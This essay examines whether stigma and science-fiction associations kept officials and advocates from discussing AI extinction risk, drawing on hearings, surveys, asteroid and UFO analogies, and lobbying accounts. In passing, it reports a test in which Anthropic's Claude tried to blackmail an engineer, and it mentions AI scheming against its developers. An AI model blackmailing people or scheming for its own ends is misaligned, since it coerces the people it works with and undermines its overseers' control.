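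A politician can also quote a warning about human extinction and then treat it as a warning about something milder. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added, calling that his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, later said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Blumenthal may simply have misunderstood the remark, and Altman had a commercial reason not to correct him.

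Experts may soften their wording too. When Bengio announced an update to the safety report in October 2025, the AI entrepreneur and campaigner Connor Leahy complained that superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control were completely absent. A politician who waits for experts to speak first and then cautiously repeats what they said may be adding to the experts' own caution.

### Leaving it out

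CeSIA's head writes that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely with him about existential risk, including his own, "obfuscate their messages in public". Someone persuaded CeSIA to remove the page on the risks from its website during a redesign. He now thinks this was a mistake, even though the site looks "a bit more institutional" without it.

His other example comes closer to showing a motive. About ten civil society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, but the draft named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and worried that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a risk they did not believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and pushed the others to name the risks,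 then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

This is first-hand testimony and a rare case in which people left their own worry out of a document and said why. They were not officials, though, and they feared being dismissed, which is broader than being ridiculed. The author also runs an organization that does advocacy, was arguing for more advocacy, and tells readers to discount his views accordingly.

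He also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15, and "takeover" in one. Because he searched for exact words, he missed groups that described the danger differently. A reader of his post estimated that about 7% of the submissions raised something like loss of control, though only around ten described it as a danger to humanity's existence. Most of the organizations that wrote them had probably never considered the subject, so the count doesn't show how many deliberately avoided it.

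Think tanks have a practical reason to be cautious, because international institutions invite groups that seem neutral and technical, and a group known for campaigning may no longer be invited. CeSIA's head calls this objection to speaking bluntly "real" and says he feels it personally. He suggests that some groups should work quietly inside these institutions while others speak bluntly outside, or that a cautious organization should invite a blunt researcher to speak. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, got officials to attend a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and some of them left shaken.

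Officials outside the United States may dislike the subject for reasons unrelated to science fiction. After an AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, reported that people in global policy circles found talk of powerful AI impolite and slightly discrediting because they saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. An advocate who expected that reaction would avoid the term whether or not it sounded like science fiction.

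Coded language protects the speaker but does little for anyone else. A legislator who is waiting for colleagues to speak first, as in Granovetter's model, might not recognize a speech about "tail end risk" as a warning. Several legislators could speak in code and each still feel alone in their concern. CeSIA's head makes a similar argument about the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can take in public without being treated as a crank. He writes that superintelligence and extinction do sound like science fiction, but that advocates who hide these ideas prevent the window "from shifting at all".

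### A clip from The Matrix

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, did the opposite at the hearing where Clark testified, which the committee had called to discuss competition with China. In his opening remarks he played what he called a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of "a rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. He then cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and said companies should build safer AI instead of bunkers. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and comply with the laws that apply to humans, and called this "just common sense".

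The hearing stayed serious despite the clip. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, talked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held, and singled out Krishnamoorthi for treating a machine uprising as possible.

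Mowshowitz found the opening excruciating and complained that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*, presumably because the army of identical Agent Smiths appears in the sequels. But he agreed that companies should build safer AI or not build AGI at all, and pointed out that nobody knew how to do what the bill required. As with Chris Murphy in 2023, some of the mockery came from someone who wanted politicians to take AI more seriously and was annoyed by a mistake.

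A politician can also use a film reference to support an argument about something else. In the summer of 2025, a legislator opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws by refusing to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". The rest of the sentence was about federalism and the rights of states. The reference to Skynet made the speech memorable, but we can infer little from it about what the speaker expected AI to do.

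### When "Super Intelligence" became official

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and say "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and that the technology was "pure genius". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". A week and a half before the order he held a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with the options "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme". He then announced his choice to the UN General Assembly.

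Lawyers at the firm Wiley explain in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that Trump defined “super intelligence” using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition includes spam filters and does not require a machine to surpass people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, but the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress changes it.

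The White House used the new name as praise in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence", and Trump wrote in the order of "limitless opportunities" for Americans. On the same day, Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

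Trump chose the word in a month when people were already using it to warn of disaster. Sinha (2026) recalls in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly and said that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha thinks that both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype rest on flawed metaphors that mislead policymakers. Trump's dislike of "artificial" went back well before that month's warnings, which is a reason to doubt that he chose the word to make it sound less threatening.

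Most officials complied. On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, possibly as a joke. People on social media ridiculed him. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Agencies still used the old term at times. The State Department described one programme as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the same web page.

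In 2018 a Lords committee set superintelligence aside in favour of "far more mundane" matters. Eight years later a cabinet secretary, Mullin, corrected a reporter for not using the word. One powerful person had changed the rewards for using it, and officials adjusted within weeks, much as Kuran's model would predict. Mullin had not necessarily changed any beliefs about machines. This suggests that the embarrassment never came from the word alone. It also makes officials' vocabulary a poor guide to their private views, whether they avoid a term or use it constantly.

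The name "Super Intelligence" has become respectable, but talk of the danger has not. A federal official can now use the term without implying a warning. Trump came closest to the older sense in early December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

Officials who do want to give a warning may now find it harder. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, using the word in its original sense, which excludes ordinary AI such as spam filters. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who said AI freaked him out, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that was close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or had reached it. He was defending the word's original meaning, though most politicians had preferred not to say the word at all a few years earlier.

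### The argument over candour

Soares thinks careful wording backfires. In his MIRI essay he argues that people are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites listeners to treat the belief as shameful. He advises advocates to answer a dismissive official by asking what the official knows that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't.

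In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares also objects to replacing extinction with a safer topic, such as job losses or terrorists who use chatbots. He argues that listeners notice when an advocate's arguments don't quite fit together, and then trust the advocate less. He adds that measures that would stop terrorists or deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence. And if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, he sees no time to lead officials gradually towards the subject of extinction.

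Soares's favourite evidence is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, in a process that might start within three years. By this account, the guests were trying not to alarm the official, who spoke more boldly than they did. But Soares doesn't name the official, and a politician who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably more worried than most. Soares says some people tell him that such officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear.

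Soares has firmer numbers for the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks they asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly and one had no time. The other, the retired general Jack Shanahan, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". A nervous adviser would not expect such respectful disagreement. However, several of these readers had left government and had less to lose. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote his essay, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. Some may have feared embarrassment, but others may have liked the book without wanting to endorse its demands.

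Soares has argued about this with a friend who helped to write SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The bill used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties and very expensive damage, and did not explicitly focus on extinction. Soares advised the drafters to say plainly that AI could wipe out humanity and to propose much tougher rules, but they did neither. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The friend concluded that Soares was wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a milder one might have survived.

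Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that politicians such as Cruz and Vance talked about AI regulation as something that would help established companies or China, and concluded that they had not understood that the danger was extinction. He also thought the bill looked suspicious, since people who believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports. Although the bill was mildly worded and its drafters had not argued for taking extinction seriously, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing.

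Soares admits that the episode doesn't settle the matter, because he and his friend could each fit it to what they already believed. The strong endorsements for his book surprised the friend, who said they were "slightly breaking" a mental model of what was acceptable to say in Washington. But the friend doubted that a blunter SB 1047 would have done better, since bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. The laughter at the White House in March 2023 over Yudkowsky's prediction supports that doubt.

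CeSIA's head knows of almost no systematic research on the question except a 2025 report by the research group Seismic. Unlike Soares, Seismic suggests starting with what people already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and only then moving on to catastrophe. That may work better with voters than with officials. CeSIA's head favours more candour overall, but he thinks it sometimes makes sense not to be "maximally blunt" in a first meeting with a policymaker, for instance when the policymaker could adopt a useful measure without believing in the catastrophe.

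## Does a link with science fiction stop people acting on a danger?

Advocates who soften their language and politicians who apologize before mentioning Skynet both assume that a danger becomes less believable when it sounds like a film. On a March 2021 podcast quoted by skluug, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said that stories in which robots come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone had "sort of damaged" work on the risk, because people with those stories in mind find the danger ridiculous. But films could also make a danger more believable by giving people a picture of something they have never seen. According to Drezner, research suggests that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. If so, *The Terminator* might have made people take the warnings more seriously.

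### Killer robots by another name

The closest experiments concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013 campaigners for a ban called them "killer robots", and critics accused the campaigners of scaring people with science fiction. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) describes a survey that the polling company YouGov ran that May to test whether the name affected public opinion.

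Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, described the survey on the blog Duck of Minerva. In the first of two questions, 500 Americans read dry military language about weapons and another 500 read about "lethal robots". In the second, half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly. The wording hardly changed their answers, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. But with only 500 people reading each version, Carpenter could have missed a gap of about six points between versions.

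A reader of the blog objected that the name's real danger was that it might remind people of the Terminator and make a serious subject easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test for that too, and that the name had little effect either way. But she had measured opposition to the weapons, not whether people took the subject seriously. If the name frightened some people and made others dismissive, these reactions could have cancelled out. She also said that campaigners had chosen the name mainly to get media attention, which seemed to have worked.

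Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, which they summarized for the politics site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

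People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this among the keenest fans. The first result might only mean that people who like such films differ from others in other ways. The second is better evidence that the films themselves mattered, because the researchers decided who got the reminder, although the group of fans was small. It also goes against the ridicule theory, because thinking about the films made people who knew them well more worried about the weapons. Drezner cites Carpenter and Young for the idea that fictional tropes prime an audience to see events in a certain way, but Carpenter and Young found this only among fans.

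The two analyses should probably not count as independent confirmations. Both describe 1,000 Americans and the same change in wording, and they may use the same survey.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested headlines because people usually encounter warnings of AI catastrophe in the news. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style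 of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent.

The researchers mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. The ridicule theory depends more on how the headlines affected belief in the catastrophe itself. On a five-point scale, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The effect is small and somewhat uncertain, but the ratings should have fallen if a plain warning of catastrophe made people scoff.

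Participants still thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. They rated the two about equally when asked how significant each would be if it happened. This is odd, since existential harm includes the end of humanity, while immediate harm includes biased software. Perhaps many participants did not imagine extinction very concretely. Fabrizio Gilardi argued in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion should not treat present and future dangers as "either-or".

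When Emma Hoes announced the results on social media, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which quotes her post, calls the phrase "totally inappropriate" but argues that her use of it makes the finding more credible, because any bias she had would have favored the opposite result. The participants never saw that phrase. They read warnings written in the style of a respected newspaper, and might have reacted differently if the warnings had been labeled "sci-fi doom".

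People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

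Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. All three would apply even without films about AI. They also suggest that blockbusters give audiences the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" and not in a policy debate, but they did not test this. They cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, which would be surprising if most people found the idea laughable. But the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, so the poor result for existential risk looks more like a sign of low priority than of ridicule.

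The method also forces people to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if its messages put nobody off. Scores depended on wording too. One unpopular sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Two of the four authors work for Seismic, and the results support its advice to start with everyday worries.

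A direct test would show two groups the same warning about superintelligence, mention *The Terminator* to only one of them, and ask both how credible they found the warning. None of these experiments did that. The participants were also members of the public, whereas the claim is about ministers, advisers and civil servants, who may worry more about reporters and colleagues than about voters. But officials still care what voters think. An aide who cut a paragraph on AI for fear that voters would laugh may have misjudged them, which would be a form of pluralistic ignorance.

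### The giggle factor

Asteroids are a better comparison in one respect, because the people who hesitated were officials. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years and could threaten civilization. By 1980 such impacts had appeared in well-known science fiction novels and in the film *Meteor*. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered "the giggle factor" of the early 1990s in an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). When someone said that these objects could be dangerous, people would laugh and ask, "Yeah, when was the last time?" They were joking about how rarely impacts happen, not about films.

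At least one senior politician was ridiculed for raising a danger associated with science fiction. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in many of the events he describes, recalls in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that columnists and humorists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle after he expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers. Quayle reportedly became angry with Pete Worden, the staff member who had arranged the speech. Hillary Clinton's advisers may have feared similar ridicule in Iowa. Quayle was an unusually easy target, though, because the media had been mocking him long before he mentioned asteroids.

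In 1990 Congress told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. A NASA committee proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. NASA sent Congress what Chapman calls "watered-down" reports in 1993, printed very few copies and issued no press releases. He says NASA wanted little to do with the subject "at least partly because of the giggle factor". Chapman was close to the events but did not work for NASA's management, and his statement is clearer than anything officials have said about AI.

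Chapman also gives other reasons why people disliked the asteroid project. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise using a nuclear explosive on a real asteroid. The Cold War had just ended, and many people suspected weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy. A headline in *The Wall Street Journal* read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Wesley Huntress, a senior NASA official, thought the search would compete for money with the basic research he preferred. An official who disliked the project for any of these reasons might have been glad that other people found it funny.

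An earlier silence was caused by overwork, not embarrassment. Participants in a 1981 NASA workshop on the danger drafted a 90-page report that never appeared. Some people later suspected that NASA had withheld it because it discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

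Congress had taken up the danger from asteroids four years before fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in July 1994, leaving dark spots as large as the Earth that people could see through small telescopes. Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014) says the collision alarmed legislators into paying for a search, but their interest began earlier, largely because of George Brown, who chaired the House science committee. David Morrison, an astronomer who led NASA's study of search telescopes, recalls that Brown took a strong personal interest in the subject. According to Morrison, Brown's committee responded to the comet by asking NASA for a plan to find 90% of the objects more than a kilometre wide within a decade.

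The new plan would have cost about $60 million over ten years, much less than the first one. NASA delivered it in August 1995 but advised Congress not to start, because money was short. By then the public had lost interest in the comet, Republicans had taken control of the House, and the aide who had kept attention on the subject for Brown had left. The comet had made the danger respectable, but it was still not a priority, and Chapman says that Congress did not hold a hearing on the plan.

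Congress returned to the subject in May 1998, two months after astronomers mistakenly announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028. Members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on the search and announced a special office that July. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out that summer. Chapman called *Armageddon* "preposterous in almost every respect", but he thought the two films were beginning to make people take the danger more seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, thinks the comet and the films helped win support from both parties, though he doubts that campaigners could repeat this success with other catastrophic risks.

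NASA's committee had called its proposed search the Spaceguard Survey, a name Arthur C. Clarke invented for his novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of the largest asteroids near the Earth. The link with science fiction may have slowed the work in the early 1990s, but a few years later it was probably helping.

### Pilots who kept quiet

In June 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, said in a report that stigma was an obstacle to collecting information on unidentified aerial phenomena, the official term for UFOs. Military pilots and analysts had described colleagues disparaging people who reported a sighting or tried to discuss one, and the ODNI thought the risk to their reputations might be keeping many of them quiet. People allege the same kind of silence about AI, but in this case a government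 agency documented it.

The follow-up, ODNI's *2022 Annual Report on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena* (2022), counted 247 new reports in 17 months, compared with 144 in the previous 17 years. It attributed the rise partly to reduced stigma and partly to a better understanding that the objects could endanger aircraft or spy for a foreign power. But officials had also found another 119 reports of earlier sightings, and adding those to the older total reduces the increase in the monthly rate from about twentyfold to about elevenfold. The navy also had no standard procedure for reporting sightings until 2019, and a simpler procedure produces more reports whether or not anyone was embarrassed before.

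Officials initially classed just over half of the 366 newly catalogued reports as ordinary objects: 163 as balloons or similar objects, 26 as drones, and six as clutter such as birds or plastic bags. The other 171 remained uncharacterized, and ODNI noted that many reports lacked enough detail for a confident explanation. Stigma can therefore keep people quiet about a subject even if the sensational version of it is false. The government also made the reports respectable without endorsing that version, since a commander could ask pilots to report strange objects for air safety without mentioning aliens.

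It would have been harder to do the same for superintelligence. Once the navy had a procedure, a pilot who had seen something had an obvious place to report it. A civil servant who worried about superintelligence in 2016 had nothing comparable to report, because the worry came from reading an argument about machines that did not exist yet.

### Presidents who took fiction seriously

In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat. In the film a teenager breaks into a military computer that treats nuclear war as a game and nearly starts a real one. A few days later Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in his book *Dark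 Territory*. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on protecting the government's computers and communications.

*WarGames* shows two dangers: an outsider breaking into a computer, and a machine in charge of nuclear weapons that its operators cannot stop. The film led to Reagan's directive on the first, probably because specialists had been warning about break-ins for years and could say what to do about them, while nobody had a comparable plan for the machine.

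Bill Clinton had a similar reaction to a novel. In early 1998 he read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials how plausible the scenario was. That May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines against biological attack. But officials had been worried about such attacks before Clinton read the book. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq had admitted to making biological weapons that year.

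Joe Biden's case is the closest to AI catastrophe. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a long executive order on AI the day the story appeared, but the White House had been preparing it since the summer, and Reed credited the film only with adding to an existing worry. Reed was also willing to tell a reporter that Biden had watched the film, so he evidently didn't think it made the president look foolish.

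These stories show that a question prompted by a film can get a serious answer, but they are easy to overrate. Presidents watch many films, and the ones that changed nothing don't get reported. A president who asks a general about a film in private also runs little risk of being laughed at. Quayle didn't have that protection, because he raised asteroids in a public speech.

### Why some warnings led to action

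Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, which seems to contradict their advice because it affected public opinion even though it was about the end of civilization. They argue that the film influenced viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the ruined cities of the Second World War. The comet that hit Jupiter gave people a similar real example of the danger from asteroids, but before 2023 they had no such example for superintelligence.

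A visible event was neither necessary nor enough to make officials act, however. Reagan acted on computer security without waiting for a disaster, while NASA turned down its own asteroid search a year after the comet. The speaker's rank doesn't explain much either, since Quayle outranked Brown. But Brown chaired a committee, so he could write instructions to NASA into a bill, where they were unlikely to be ridiculed. He also kept at it for years. Brad Sherman was just as persistent about AI, but he did not chair the committee that heard his warning.

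In all the cases that led to action, officials had something definite to do. They could pay for telescopes, tighten computer security, buy vaccines or give pilots a form to fill in. Having a remedy did not guarantee action, since NASA had a plan for telescopes in 1992 and did not carry it out. These are also only a few famous cases, and dangers that governments ignored completely are harder to find. Still, the pattern fits Jack Clark's complaint that many long-term problems of AI went undiscussed because nobody knew what to do about them. But the British MPs of 2016 did have a definite proposal, Huw Price's for a standing body on long-term questions, and they could have adopted it without mentioning extinction.

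## What happened when lawmakers were asked about extinction directly?

The headline and message experiments tested members of the public. From the spring of 2023, campaigners raised the danger directly with legislators and their staff, and some asked them to sign a public statement that included the word "extinction". These meetings are the closest thing to a test of whether fear of ridicule was holding politicians back, though they weren't designed as an experiment and campaigners wrote most of the accounts.

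### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had also won the Turing Award, did not sign. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

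The organizers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the sentence "aims to overcome this obstacle". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". They did not explain why voicing concerns was difficult. The reason could have been ridicule or the moral disapproval that Jack Clark had described the year before.

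Officials did begin to talk about AI differently that year. In March, when reporters at the White House laughed at a prediction that everyone would die, Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* described the administration as "largely on the sidelines" of the debate about AI. By the autumn, Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak had both quoted the extinction statement in prepared speeches. The statement gave them something to quote, but OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March, Hinton had left Google in May so that he could warn about AI, and Britain was preparing its summit. Von der Leyen and Sunak may have become more worried, or they may only have become more comfortable expressing worries they already had.

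### Congressional staff in 2023

One of the people who helped draft the statement, who writes as Orpheus, spent May and June 2023 in Washington meeting congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Orpheus and hath, describes the visit. Orpheus worked on projects at the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience. Before going, Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent person said outright that Orpheus should not go.

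Orpheus emailed offices cold and got between 50 and 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and legislative director. Orpheus had half expected them to say, "That sounds like sci-fi." Instead, the typical staffer had been too busy with many other priorities to learn about AI and was delighted to meet someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Many said they could see how AI might endanger global security. Some said they were "actually quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs" and glad that other people were working on it. These staffers mentioned Skynet to explain their worry and don't seem to have been joking.

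Few of the staffers planned to do anything about extinction, though Orpheus thought that many were sincerely concerned. Orpheus thought these staffers did not intend to work on it or expect their member of Congress to. About a tenth of the offices were considering any AI legislation. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. Many asked whether Orpheus had brought a draft bill. Orpheus had brought only ideas for one and later regretted not having a draft.

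The staffers' behaviour looks more like neglect than worry they were afraid to voice. They said they had been too busy to look into AI, and someone who tells a stranger they fear Skynet is not badly embarrassed by it, at least in private. But they might have been more careful in front of a reporter, and none of them had to put anything in writing.

Orpheus also warns that staffers have to be kind to visitors and would never say "I thought you were an idiot". Their later actions are more reliable evidence than what they said. Some shared drafts their offices were working on or introduced Orpheus to colleagues, and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress, two in all. But the people who answered an email about AI were probably more interested in it than those who ignored it. The pitch was also milder than the dialogue's title suggests. Orpheus usually listed loss of control and superintelligence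 among several other dangers, rarely made them the main point, and would emphasize them more next time. Staffers who seemed to agree may therefore have been agreeing about another danger, such as terrorists misusing AI.

After 30 May, Orpheus began to mention the extinction statement in meetings. Comparing the earlier meetings with the later ones might have shown how much the 350 respectable signatories helped, but Orpheus describes all the meetings together. Orpheus says the pressure to be less direct came from other people working on AI safety in Washington, and was surprised by how strong it was. Advocates at that point seem to have feared more ridicule from Congress than they received.

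### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asked politicians for a public commitment. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts among them. When its staff first showed their statement to several MPs and aides, all of them said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

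García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three of the lawmakers she briefed signed.

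García Martínez's briefings lasted about 45 minutes. She began by handing over the 2023 statement with its list of names and explaining who Hinton and Bengio were. She did this rather than assert that AI might cause extinction, because the listener would ask "How so?" and she thought a campaigner lacked the authority to answer convincingly. The parliamentarian would read down the page, sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explained why the people building the technology were worried: engineers train AI systems on data without writing out their abilities line by line, so even the developers don't fully understand how the systems work.

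The MPs and aides who predicted failure knew Parliament well, and judging what colleagues will sign is part of their work. By García Martínez's account, they objected to the strength of the wording. They expected other politicians not to sign, and they were wrong. A politician who shared that expectation would have expected to be alone on the list, where ridicule would hurt most. If ControlAI had taken the advice and removed the word "extinction", nobody would have tested the prediction, and everyone would have gone on believing it. This is good evidence that people in Parliament overestimated the risk of ridicule, and better than most because they made the prediction before anyone knew the outcome.

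The signatures are weaker evidence that parliamentarians had been hiding their fears. García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. Many of the signatories probably became worried during or soon after the briefing. In December 2025 Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Lawmakers who haven't heard of the dangers can't be keeping quiet about them out of embarrassment, though embarrassment may have kept their advisers from mentioning them.

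The objections García Martínez heard were rarely about science fiction. Some parliamentarians suspected technology executives of exaggerating to attract investment. One said that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk: "That is what boards are for!" An aide said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. Others asked how a government that could not get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something so powerful. She did sometimes have to correct the idea, which films may encourage, that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. But someone who finds ChatGPT unimpressive and doubts that its successors will take over the world is expressing disbelief in the risk rather than a fear of sounding like science fiction.

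Two-thirds of the people she briefed did not sign, and her account doesn't separate those who were unconvinced from those who were convinced but nervous. Everyone she met had already agreed to a meeting about the risks of AI. She thinks, as Orpheus did, that politeness makes what people say unreliable, so she counts signatures.

### How fast support grew

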